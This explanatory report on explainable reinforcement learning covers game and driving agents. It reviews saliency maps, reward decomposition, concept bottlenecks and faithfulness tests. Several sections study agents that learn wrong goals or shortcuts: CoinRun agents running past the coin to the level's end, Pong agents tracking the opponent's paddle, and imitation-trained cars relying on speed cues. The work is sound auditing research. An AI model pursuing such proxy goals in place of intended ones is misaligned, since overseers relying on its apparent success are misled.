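# Explaining reinforcement learning policies in driving and games: evidence from debugging, auditing and trust studies

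## What is being explained, and what is the explanation for?

Explainable reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make the behaviour of self-taught programs understandable to people. Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Such agents play video games, switch traffic lights and drive cars. Training produces a policy, the rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes. In most current agents, the policy is a neural network. No programmer wrote the rule, and an engineer can inspect every number in the network and still not know why the car braked.

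*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) covers papers up to 2024, including 238 that fall directly within the field. Only 55 of those include a user study. For the other 183, the evidence that the method explains something to somebody is its designers' judgement or measures that involve no people. That is weak evidence for giving the method to a test engineer or a safety driver.

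### A car, a cyclist and two actions

Suppose a car is following a cyclist down a narrow street, and the cyclist will soon have to swing out around a parked van. The observation is what the car's sensors deliver at that moment, such as a camera image and the car's speed. It may leave out part of the true situation (the state), since the van could be hiding a child. The agent has two actions, brake and continue. Its designers reward progress, subtract a little for harsh braking, and subtract 100 for a collision. All numbers in this example are invented.

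A good driver must look further ahead than the next reward, so many agents learn action values, or Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the total future reward that the agent expects if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

Here $s$ is the state, $a$ the action, $\pi$ the policy and $r_0, r_1, r_2$ the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. If braking beside the cyclist has a Q-value of 6 and continuing has a Q-value of 2, the agent brakes.

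The values come from experience. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm, the agent compares its old estimate with what it has just seen and moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the new evidence:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)$$

Early in training, the estimate for "continue" might be 12. The agent continues, earns 1 point for progress, and finds the cyclist directly in front of it, in a state $s'$ where even the best action is worth −10. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this experience gives "continue" a value of 1 − 9 = −8, and with $\alpha = 0.1$, the estimate drops from 12 to 10. After many more encounters, most of them harmless, it reaches 2. Other algorithms adjust the policy directly and may never compute Q-values, so not every agent can be explained by displaying them.

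### Game agents and driving policies

Atari console games from the 1970s and 1980s are a standard test bed. An agent typically learns to play them from the screen pixels and the score, with a single network that maps the image to joystick movements. Researchers can restart the game as often as they like, and a crash does no harm.

Driving policies are trained in more varied ways. Some learn by copying recorded human driving (imitation learning) and never receive a reward. This kind of training can treat safe and dangerous deviations from the human's driving alike. *DriveDPO* (2025), a paper on safer training for driving policies, gives the example of emergency braking, where a plan that stops short of where the human stopped tends to be safe and one that runs past that point may end in a rear-end collision, yet a common error measure penalises both equally. Inverse reinforcement learning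 instead uses human driving to infer a reward that would make such driving sensible, and a policy can then train on that reward.

Many recent systems mix the methods. According to *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026), reinforcement learning is distinctively valuable in driving for refining a policy towards long-term goals such as safety margins and comfort, more than for teaching it to drive from scratch. For example, in selected test scenes, the first-stage model in *ExploreVLA* (2026) collided with a vehicle, passed dangerously close to pedestrians and ran a stop sign. A second stage of reinforcement learning corrected those failures.

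How a policy was trained limits what can be explained about it. A driving policy trained only by imitation has no reward to break down and usually no action values, but one can still ask which part of the image it depends on. This report includes studies of such policies, labeled as imitation-trained, because the person at the wheel faces the same problem however the policy learned.

A driving policy is also often part of a larger system. Perception software may turn the camera image into a list of objects that the policy takes as input, and hand-written safety rules may override the policy's choice. If the car brakes because a safety rule overrode the policy, even a perfect explanation of the policy will give the wrong reason for the braking. This problem rarely arises in game studies, so their results may not carry over to cars.

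### Kinds of explanation

Several explanations address a single decision, such as why the car braked just now.

A saliency map marks the parts of an observation on which an action or value depends most, by some measure. One way to make one is to blur a small patch of the image, measure how much the policy's output changes, and repeat across the image. If blurring a cyclist in a driving scene lowers the value of braking from 6 to 3 and blurring the sky changes nothing, the map highlights the cyclist but not the sky. The map shows only location, so the viewer has to guess whether the cyclist's distance, direction of travel, or yellow jacket mattered.

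A counterfactual state is a slightly changed version of the situation in which the agent would choose a different action. If the parked van were ten metres further up the road, the car would continue, so the van affects its decision, presumably because it forces the cyclist out. The changed situation has to be one that could occur. Saulières reproduces a case from the game Ms. Pac-Man in which the generated image changed the agent's move, but the player's character had vanished from the maze.

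Reward decomposition displays how much each kind of reward contributes to the expected value of each action. For the car it might look like this:

| Expected future reward (invented) | Brake | Continue |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 7 | 10 |
| Comfort | −1 | 0 |
| Safety | 0 | −8 |
| Total Q-value | 6 | 2 |

The agent brakes, giving up 3 points of progress and 1 of comfort to avoid an expected loss of 8 in safety. Designers must keep the kinds of reward separate to produce this display, and it does not show what in the image led the agent to expect the safety loss.

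A concept explanation uses named human categories that the policy computes or that engineers make it compute. For example, a car might show its driver "close to cyclist" as it brakes. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) put such a system, a "concept-wrapper network", on a real car.

None of these shows how the car behaves in general. Policy summaries are meant to do that with a short selection of clips or states. HIGHLIGHTS, a widely used algorithm, uses the agent's Q-values to pick out important states and adds the moments just before and after each one. For the car, a summary might show the van and the cyclist, a red light and a merging lorry, and skip an hour of empty road. Researchers call explanations of one decision local and explanations of overall behaviour global. Even if a person understands every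 local explanation they see, those explanations may cover an unrepresentative set of decisions.

Methods also differ in when they produce the explanation. Post-hoc methods interpret an opaque policy after training, whereas intrinsic methods, as *TREX* (2026) defines them, restrict the agent from the start to structures people can follow, such as decision trees. A tree for the car might contain the branch "if a cyclist is within 15 metres and there is an obstacle ahead, brake". This branch is the reason the car brakes if the tree is the policy, but if someone fitted the tree afterwards to mimic a neural network, it is a guess about the network. That guess is reliable only to the extent that the tree and the network agree.

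The faithfulness of an explanation is the degree to which it reports what actually determines the policy's choice. Suppose a car brakes near a cyclist and its display gives the reason as "close to cyclist". If every cyclist in training wore a yellow jacket, the policy may have learned to brake for yellow, a spurious cue that accompanied success in training without causing it. The explanation would then be reassuring but false, and the car might not brake for a cyclist in a dark coat.

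### Three people who want an explanation

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) divides the uses of explanation into debugging and teaming. Its debugging category includes both checking an agent before release and investigating its faults afterwards. Teaming covers people who work with a running agent, including those who oversee it. Debugging is worth splitting further, because fixing an agent and deciding whether it may go on the road are different jobs.

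A developer usually has the code, the training data and the reward function, and can retrain the agent overnight. Often the developer already knows that something is wrong, because the car brakes late, and wants the cause. The table of rewards above is useful to a developer because, if the values in the progress row are much larger than those in the safety row, it shows an obvious number to change.

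An auditor checking a system before release starts with no such hint. The fault may lie in a situation that none of the demonstration clips shows, so covering many situations matters more than explaining each one in detail. The auditor may also have no access to the network's internals, but does not need to identify the exact cause. Finding that the car fails near cyclists in dark clothing is enough to withhold approval.

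A user or safety driver cannot alter the policy and has only seconds to decide whether to take over. At 50 km/h, a table of expected rewards is worse than no explanation, while a warning that the car has not detected a cyclist could prevent an accident. Gyevnar and Towers argue that an explanation built to help a researcher debug will not calibrate an end user's trust. A method's success with developers is therefore weak evidence that it will help drivers.

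### The ladder from satisfaction to reliance

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, proposed a chain of effects for judging whether an explanation has worked. Explanations that are good and satisfy users help them build a good mental model, meaning sound beliefs about how the system works and what it will do. The mental model in turn leads to appropriate trust and good performance. They offered this chain "by hypothesis", a qualification that deserves more attention than it tends to get, because a researcher who measures only whether explanations are good and satisfying has to assume the rest.

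Studies of game agents and driving policies measure outcomes that can be ranked roughly from lowest to highest: satisfaction, prediction, fault detection, diagnosis, repair, and appropriate reliance.

Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand. It is easy to measure with a questionnaire, but the feeling can be wrong, and users sometimes realize this themselves. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which users gave a lower rating after taking a test of their mental models. Misleading explanations can also produce this feeling. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work by Lakkaraju and Bastani, in which participants trusted the same biased model almost ten times more when its explanations were misleading than when they truthfully revealed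 the bias.

Prediction is harder to fake, because the person says what the agent will do in a given scene and the researcher checks the answer. But a high score can overstate what the person has learned. If the car continues in 95 of every 100 moments, someone who always answers "continue" gets 95% right without learning anything. If an explanation contains the next action, the person can simply read the answer from it. A correct prediction also doesn't show that the person can tell whether the action is a good one. They may rightly expect the car to pass a van at full speed and never notice that this is a mistake.

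The best direct evidence for a gap here comes from outside reinforcement learning. Buçinca and colleagues built a simulated AI that judged whether a plate of food exceeded a given fat content and was wrong in a quarter of cases. In one online experiment, with 183 participants in the final analysis, people predicted the AI's verdict. In another, people made the judgement themselves with the AI's advice. The explanations were either similar example plates or lists of recognised ingredients. People who predicted the AI's verdict preferred and trusted the examples more, while those who made the judgement themselves preferred and trusted the ingredient lists more but caught the AI's errors better with the examples. A prediction test forces participants to study the explanation, whereas a person busy with a real task may barely glance at it. It is unclear how far these results apply to driving,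 though a driver surely has less attention to spare than someone judging a photograph of food.

Detection means noticing that the agent is faulty, and diagnosis means identifying the fault. Researchers often test both with planted faults, which they build into an agent so that the right answer is known. A passenger can detect that the car brakes late for cyclists, but the cause might be a sensor that overestimates distance, a reliance on yellow jackets, or a badly chosen discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a −100 penalty for a collision three steps ahead is discounted to about −97. With $\gamma = 0.3$, it is discounted to −2.7, so a few points of reward for progress outweigh it. All three faults look the same to a passenger, but each needs a different remedy.

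Repair, meaning making the agent perform well again, takes engineering skill and training data as well as a diagnosis. A developer who knows about the yellow jackets still needs ten thousand scenes with cyclists in dark coats, and retraining on them may make the agent worse at something else. In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) propose scoring explanations by how well a coding model repairs broken agents with them. They expect that even a coder who is told the fault will not always fix it fully. A successful repair also doesn't prove that the developer understood the fault, because retraining on more varied data can eliminate the late braking without revealing its cause.

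Appropriate reliance, or calibrated trust, means relying on the agent only where it is competent. A rise in trust is therefore not a success in itself. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) states that an explanation should raise trust only where the trust is justified. Trust questionnaires measure attitudes, which may not predict whether a driver will take the wheel in time. Repairing the agent also leaves the driver's beliefs about it unchanged. A driver who rightly learned to take over near every cyclist before the repair will keep doing so afterwards unless something shows them that the car has changed.

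## Have explanations exposed agents that rely on the wrong cue?

Researchers have found real agents that, like the invented car that brakes for yellow jackets, do well in training for bad reasons. An explanation can be credited with such a discovery if it points to a cue that nobody suspected and a later test shows that the agent depends on it. If the researchers planted the cue, a map that highlights it shows only that the method can work. In several of the best-known cases, researchers used no explanations and found the problem by changing the game, or by letting the policy drive, and watching it fail.

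### Blurring the screen

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, built saliency maps for game agents by blurring the screen one patch at a time. Their method takes the current frame $I_t$ and a point $(i,j)$ on it, and mixes the frame with a blurred copy of itself so that the picture is blurriest at that point and stays sharp further away:

$$I'_t = M_{ij} \odot B_t + (1 - M_{ij}) \odot I_t$$

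Here $I'_t$ is the altered frame, $B_t$ is the blurred copy, $M_{ij}$ is a bell-shaped mask centred on the point, and $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The policy then runs again with the altered frame in place of the current one and all earlier frames unchanged. The score of the point is half the squared change in the policy's output:

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left\|\pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t})\right\|^2$$

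Here $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames so far, $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with the last frame blurred, and $\pi_u$ is the list of raw scores, one per action, that the network turns into probabilities. Greydanus and colleagues used a blur because the simpler method, pasting in a grey square, adds edges and colour that the network may react to.

Suppose an agent's raw scores for left, stay and right are 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1, and blurring the ball changes them to 1.2, 0.9 and 0.1 (invented numbers). The changes are 0.8, 0.4 and 0, so the ball's patch gets a value of ½(0.64 + 0.16) = 0.4. If blurring an empty corner changes one score by 0.1, the corner gets 0.005. Repeating this at every fifth pixel gives the map. This agent would still go left with the ball blurred, so a bright patch doesn't necessarily decide the action. And because the formula squares the changes, the map doesn't show whether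 the ball made going left more or less likely.

The agents in the case study had two outputs, a policy (the "actor") and an estimate of future reward (the "critic"), and each gets its own saliency map. In Pong, a table-tennis game with a paddle on each side, the agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. After watching plain video, the researchers thought the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But the saliency maps were nearly dark except for the agent's own paddle as the ball approached, and even the ball hardly registered. They concluded that the agent was exploiting the predictable movements of the ball and the opponent, and had overfitted to that opponent. Nobody seems to have suspected this beforehand, so the maps may have revealed a problem that was really new. However, the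 agent had a memory, and the maps are made by blurring only the latest frame, so the agent may have barely reacted to a blurred ball because it remembered where the ball had just been. Testing the agent against a different opponent would have helped to settle the matter, but the paper reports no such test.

The maps also suggested what was wrong with three weak agents. The Ms. Pac-Man agent seemed to track the corridors it had cleared instead of the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the reward function, where they noticed that there was no penalty for being caught by a ghost. An agent in Frostbite focused on the goal at the top of the screen instead of the ice floe it was about to jump to, and one in the racing game Enduro tracked distant mountains and missed the car ahead. These diagnoses are plausible, but the researchers already knew the agents played badly and didn't test the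 diagnoses by repairing them.

### The hint-pixel study

Greydanus and colleagues tested saliency maps on agents with a planted fault. They added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, which encoded a strong expert agent's most likely move, and trained agents by imitation to predict the expert's moves. These agents could read the hint and ignore the game. Control agents saw random values in the same pixels, so they had to use the game itself. Both kinds reached or exceeded human baselines, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. The saliency maps clearly distinguished them in all three games tested.

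Thirty-one students at Oregon State University then judged two Breakout agents, one of each kind. They watched plain clips and answered questions, then watched the same clips with saliency maps and answered again.

| Which agent has the more robust strategy? | Video only | Video with saliency |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Hint-pixel agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

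That is a rise from 11 participants answering correctly to 18. Participants were also asked what each agent mainly used to make its decisions. For the hint-pixel agent, 67.7% named the ball after the plain clips, and the same share named the hint pixels after the maps. Participants who had switched generally wrote that they did so because the first agent attended to "the green dots".

The maps probably helped, but the study is weak evidence for anything broader. Every student saw the plain clips first, and no comparison group watched them twice, so some of the gain may come from a second viewing. Thirteen of the 31 still failed to pick the control agent. The planted cue was also unusually easy to recognise as wrong, since a row of dots above the playing field is not part of Breakout. A cue that belongs in the game, such as the opponent, would look normal on the same map.

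### CoinRun and the coin that didn't matter

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts on the left, dodges enemies, saws and lava, and earns its only reward by reaching a coin at the far end. The game generates a new level each time, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a route.

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained a strong CoinRun agent and built an interface to study it. The interface uses attribution, a method related to saliency, to estimate how much each part of a hidden layer contributed to the network's output. It also groups the layer's signals into a few features. The researchers looked at the images that activated each feature and gave it a label, such as "coin", "buzzsaw obstacle" or "long left-facing wall".

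The agent failed about one level in 200, and the researchers could usually work out why. In one failure, a moving enemy briefly hid a saw, and the agent, which had no memory, jumped too far. The interface also revealed errors that did not cause failures. The estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because a yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, activated the coin feature. At another point it fell from 94% to 85% because the network misidentified the agent's own crouching figure as a saw. The researchers searched, without a particular cue in mind, for moments when the outcome and the agent's expectation disagreed, and then used attribution to find the cause.

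The researchers also tested their labels by editing the network by hand to remove its response to one feature at a time, then running each version on 10,000 levels. Blinding the agent to saws raised the share of levels lost to saws from 0.37% to 12.76% and left other failures almost unchanged. Blinding it to left-moving enemies raised losses to those enemies from 0.16% to 4.69%. This is much better evidence than a convincing picture, because the labels predicted which failures would increase. But when the researchers made the saws invisible in the game itself, the original agent lost 32.20% of levels to them, far more than the edited agent lost with the saws visible. The network therefore had other ways of detecting saws that the interface had not identified.

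In a further experiment, they trained an agent on only 100 levels, expecting its features to be harder to interpret. The agent completed over 99.9% of those levels but only 62% to 64% of new ones. Its features focused on irrelevant background objects, and its value estimate rose so smoothly that the agent appeared to have memorised the number of steps to the end. The drop on new levels revealed a problem, and attribution suggested what it was, though that suggestion depends on judgement. When two researchers rated this agent's features, one found 52.5% of them interpretable and the other found 8.75%.

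None of this showed whether a CoinRun agent is pursuing the coin. During training the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so getting the coin and running to the end earn the same reward. To separate the two goals, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in the usual way and then moved the coin. The agents still jumped over obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The paper calls this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

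The researchers designed the experiment around a cue they already suspected, and they exposed the agent's reliance on it by changing the environment. Attribution came afterwards. They compared the critic's estimates on 950 images with and without a visible coin. The coin made no discernible difference, while being near the end of the level raised the estimate a lot. Their attribution map highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. An auditor with only that map would have seen the coin highlighted and might well have been satisfied that the agent was pursuing it. In hindsight, the feature that Hilton and colleagues had labelled "long left-facing wall" looks like a hint, although they studied a different agent trained on a slightly different version of the game.

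Another of their tests shows that explaining a policy through its value estimates can be misleading. They made the end wall permeable. The critic gave the highest value to standing just left of the wall, so an agent that followed its critic should have stopped there. Instead, in all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it kept going right and passed through. The actor and critic had learned different wrong goals, so even a perfectly accurate explanation of the critic would have misdescribed the agent's behavior.

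Agents pick up some coins just by running into them, so a success rate alone can mislead. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper named after the game, a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, against a baseline of 55.50%. The paper attributes the difference to the agent's skill at staying alive. More varied training largely fixes the problem. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when just 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicated the result, found that spreading coins over the last fifth of the level in training was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. The hard part for developers is therefore suspecting the cue, since they can easily remove it once they do.

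### The wrong paddle in Pong

The best evidence that people can discover a wrong cue through explanations comes from a Pong agent. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents called SCoBots, which contain two "concept bottlenecks" in a row. A concept bottleneck is a stage in a model that passes on only named quantities. The first lists the objects on the screen with their positions, sizes and colours. The second computes relations between them, such as the speed of the ball or the vertical distance between two objects. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these relations, and an algorithm then converts the network into a decision tree. The tree plays the game, so anyone who reads it is reading the policy itself. However, someone must supply the objects and relations. In these experiments,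 the object list came almost error-free from the game console's memory, and cars have no equivalent source.

In Pong, the tree chose moves based on the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. Puzzled, the researchers examined how the opponent moves. Its paddle follows the ball's height with a slight delay, and the two heights had a correlation of 99.6% over 100,000 frames of random play. The opponent's paddle may be a more reliable signal of where the ball is than the ball itself, because the ball flickers on the screen and the paddle doesn't.

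To check, they made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. Scores fell to the level of random play, both for SCoBots and for ordinary deep agents that play from pixels. The second result matters more because the tree described only the SCoBot, so it took the changed game to extend the finding to other agents. An invisible opponent is unfamiliar to a network trained on pixels, and that alone could explain some of the drop in its score, so the researchers also used a version in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. Together, the two results led them to doubt the deep agents' importance maps.

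Those maps highlighted both paddles and the ball, which is what one would hope to see from a good player. But a map of this kind can't distinguish an agent that watches the opponent in order to shoot past it from one that uses the opponent to locate the ball. The maps also look very different from the ones Greydanus and colleagues had published for their Pong agent, which highlighted little except the agent's own paddle. Both sets may be accurate, since the agents and methods differed, but neither led anyone to suspect that an agent was using the opponent's paddle to locate the ball.

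Delfosse and colleagues describe the shortcut as previously unknown, and their account supports this, since they started with the tree, then inspected the opponent, and then ran the test. An earlier suspicion that a Pong agent had overfitted to its opponent was close but did not identify the cue. Delfosse and colleagues corrected the problem simply by removing the opponent from the list of objects the agent may use. The resulting agents could play both normal Pong and the version with the invisible opponent. On normal Pong they averaged 17.5 points, against 17.2 for SCoBots that could use the opponent, so the cue was unnecessary. Pixel-based agents have no such list, so a developer could not correct them this way.

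### How common are such shortcuts?

The invisible opponent comes from a collection of altered Atari games. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced the collection, with 50 variations on 16 games, to test whether agents have learned what they seem to have learned. By the following year it had more than 224 variations on over 33 games, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) used it for a broad survey of how agents perform when games are made easier. An agent may do worse on a harder version only because that version is harder, but if it does worse at crossing a road once all the cars have stopped, something was wrong with how it crossed before.

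Every type of agent tested lost performance overall across about 30 variations on 17 games. SCoBots lost the least, around 20%. For comparison, more than a hundred people recruited online each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and one variation. People improved on 13 of the 15 games and got worse on two, Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. The best pixel-based agent, trained with a method called IMPALA, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the same 15 games. Changes of colour had little effect on object-based agents, but they still did badly on most changes to the gameplay.

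Blüml and colleagues conclude that agents consistently rely on shortcuts. Their results make it hard to dispute that agents are brittle, but they don't measure the share of agents or games with a shortcut. The researchers picked the 15 variations because most agents did badly on them and they expected that people would not. A drop in performance also doesn't identify the cue. An agent that can't cross between stationary cars may have used the movement of the traffic to time its steps, or it may never have seen a stationary car. Blüml and colleagues hold that altering the environment is the only way to demonstrate reliance on a shortcut explicitly. This seems right as a claim about proof, and the Pong case fits it. But there are endless ways to alter a game, and in Pong the researchers knew which object to hide because of the decision tree.

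### The brake light

In driving, the best-known studies of this problem concern policies trained by imitation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates it with two networks trained on the same recordings of a human driver. One sees the road and the dashboard, and the other sees the same picture with the dashboard covered. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, a driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago, so the light predicts braking very well. The first network learns to brake when the light is on, but on the road the light comes on only after the car brakes, so the network doesn't start braking. The second network, which can't see the light, drives better.

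The brake-lamp example is a thought experiment, although people often cite it as if it had happened with a real car. It is still the standard example, and *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) both use it. Both trace the false link between the lamp and braking to a common cause, a road hazard that makes the driver brake and so lights the lamp.

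De Haan and colleagues planted an equivalent cue in their 2019 experiments. In Pong, Enduro and another Atari game, they drew a small symbol on the screen showing the expert's previous action, and in two simpler control tasks they added that action to the inputs. The policies with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never did. In Pong, the policy with the symbol was better at predicting the expert's moves on held-out recordings but earned less reward when it played. The usual check on an imitation policy, its accuracy on recordings it hasn't seen, favoured the faulty policy because the cue also holds in those recordings.

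Evidence from more realistic driving comes from Wang and colleagues, who tested two policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The policies were identical except that only one received the car's recent trajectory as an input.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out driving (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
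| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence of causal confusion in realistic settings. Their account predicts this pattern, but the spread in collisions is large, and the comparison doesn't show which part of the history misled the policy.

In all of these cases the researchers suspected or planted the cue, then confirmed the problem from how the policy drove or played, without using saliency maps. Their remedy does, however, produce something like an explanation. Each feature of the observation may or may not be a real cause of the expert's action, so $n$ features give $2^n$ possible sets of causes. The researchers train a single network to act under all of them by hiding a random selection of features each time. They then run the network in the environment with different selections hidden and use the rewards to estimate which features help.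 Alternatively, they ask the expert what to do in the situations where the network's actions differ most between selections. Either method produces a list of features the policy should depend on, without any need to interpret the network.

The algorithm works best when the observation already consists of separate, meaningful features, unlike a camera image. Another limitation, according to *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021), is that the algorithm's complexity grows exponentially with the number of features.

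### Cars that would not start again

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) found a case of causal confusion that no one had introduced deliberately. They trained policies to imitate an expert driving program in the CARLA driving simulator and tested them on routes with traffic lights, pedestrians and other cars. The policies received a camera image, a navigation command and the car's current speed. Some stopped too often and had trouble moving off again.

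Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem and attribute it to the training data. While a car waits at a red light, the expert does not accelerate in nearly all of the recorded moments. Low speed therefore predicts "don't accelerate" extremely well, and a policy can learn that rule without learning anything about the light. When a car following that rule stops, its low speed becomes a reason to stay stopped. The researchers had a general suspicion because they knew the earlier work on causal confusion and were studying whether it occurs in realistic driving. They recognised this form of it from the cars' behaviour and their knowledge of the data.

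More driving data won't necessarily help, because most driving consists of a few simple behaviours and a larger set of recordings may mainly add more of the same. Codevilla and colleagues found that performance in unfamiliar settings could even get worse as the number of demonstrations grew. Deleting the cue, as Delfosse and colleagues did with the opponent in Pong, won't work either, because a policy given only a single image and not its speed can't tell whether it needs to brake. Codevilla and colleagues instead keep speed as an input but also train the network to estimate it from the image. To do this, the network has to detect visible features related to speed, such as free road, curves and the state of the traffic lights, so it has less need to rely on the speed input.

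A saliency map of the camera image would have been a poor tool for finding this fault, because the misleading cue was a number that entered the network separately and so could not be highlighted in the image.

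## How can we tell whether an explanation shows what the policy really uses?

The Pong agents' importance maps did not indicate that the agents were using the opponent's paddle to find the ball. A map can mislead because it misrepresents the network, or because a reader draws an unsupported conclusion from an accurate map. Inspecting the map alone reveals neither error. Researchers test the conclusion by changing the game and checking whether the result fits it. They test the map itself by changing the network and checking whether the map changes too.

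### Changing the game

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) first examined a set of 90 papers and found 11 that drew conclusions about an agent from its saliency maps, with 46 such claims in all. Every claim treated the bright areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also proposed what the agent had learned. Only three came with further evidence, and for one of them that evidence was more saliency maps. Some claims were also impossible to refute. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy, and it is hard to think of an experiment that would count against that.

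Atrey and colleagues recommend writing each claim as a prediction of the form "if certain objects are bright on the saliency map, the agent has learned to recognise something specific, which makes it behave in a specific way". The researcher then tests the prediction by changing the game. The change should be one the game itself could produce, because a blurred or painted-over patch gives the network a picture unlike anything it saw in training, and its response may mean little. To make such changes, they used ToyBox, a rewritten set of Atari games in which a researcher can set the internal state, such as an enemy's position, and let the game draw the screen as usual.

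One of their games was Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man in that the player has to cover every passage on a board while avoiding enemies. The maps almost always highlighted the player's own figure, as expected, but the score display was often just as bright. One possible reason was that Amidar is deterministic, so an agent that has memorised a route could use the score to tell how far along it is. To test this, the researchers reset the displayed score to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000.

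The agent's total reward changed under all four changes to the score, typically because the agent died early, which confirmed that the score mattered. But the score stayed about as bright on the map each time, and changes in its brightness correlated only weakly with changes in reward. The correlations ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, and all but one were statistically insignificant. The map therefore showed that the agent used the score, but not how it used it.

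Enemies also seemed to become brighter on the maps as they approached the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies. Measurements across 1,000 frames mostly did not support this impression. One enemy did get brighter as the distance shrank (a correlation of −0.275), but another got slightly dimmer (0.119). When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations for all five lay between −0.063 and 0.039, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The maps were therefore no evidence that the agent had learned this skill. The agent may still have responded to nearby enemies, because the test measured the brightness of the map and not whether the agent dodged.

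A similar problem affected the famous claim that Breakout agents learn to open a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it. In one frame, the tunnel was bright on the saliency map. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became brighter or dimmer depending on the direction, and shifting the ball and paddle too did not restore the pattern. The original map may have been accurate for that frame, but it was a mistake to treat it as evidence about tunnels in general. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring ideas about an agent but can't establish them. Their experiments cover only one type of agent in two games, but the Pong case supports the same conclusion.

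### Scrambling the network

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, tested saliency maps from five methods that cover or blur parts of the screen. They used agents playing Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, with 1,000 game states from each game.

Their first test, which Adebayo and colleagues had developed for image classifiers, replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers. The researchers randomised the output layer and made a new map, then did the same with each earlier layer in turn until nothing the agent had learned was left. A faithful map should change a great deal during this process. If it stays the same, it reflects the picture on the screen rather than what the agent has learned.

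Most of the methods passed. The main exception was the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, whose maps changed little when the output layer became random, although that layer most directly influences the agent's choice. Huber and colleagues found the cause by altering the method one piece at a time. Covering patches in black instead of blurring them made little difference. Counting only the change in the chosen action's value, instead of summing the changes for all actions, made the maps depend much more on the output layer.

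Suppose an agent scores left, stay and right at 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1, and goes left. Blurring a patch leaves the score for left at 2.0 but raises the other two to 1.1 and 0.7. The original formula gives the patch a substantial brightness of ½(0.36 + 0.36) = 0.36, although the score for left hasn't changed, while the revised calculation gives it zero.

Despite this result, the blurring method must pick up something about what a network has learned, because in the hint-pixel study it clearly distinguished two agents that played alike. But the result is a reason to be careful with more detailed interpretations of its maps, such as the diagnosis of the Pong agent that seemed to ignore the ball. The other apparent failure, by a method called LIME, was probably an artefact. LIME first divides the screen into fixed regions, so its maps share the same outlines even when the regions differ in brightness.

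Passing the randomisation test shows only that a map depends on the network. To measure a map's accuracy, Huber and colleagues covered the whole screen and then uncovered it about 1% at a time, starting with the pixels that the map ranked highest. If the map is right, the network's output for its original action should recover quickly. They measured both the Q-value, which is high whenever the agent is doing well, and the advantage, which is how much better the chosen action is than the situation's overall value. In driving, for example, an empty street raises the Q-values of both braking and continuing, while a cyclist ahead raises the advantage of braking.

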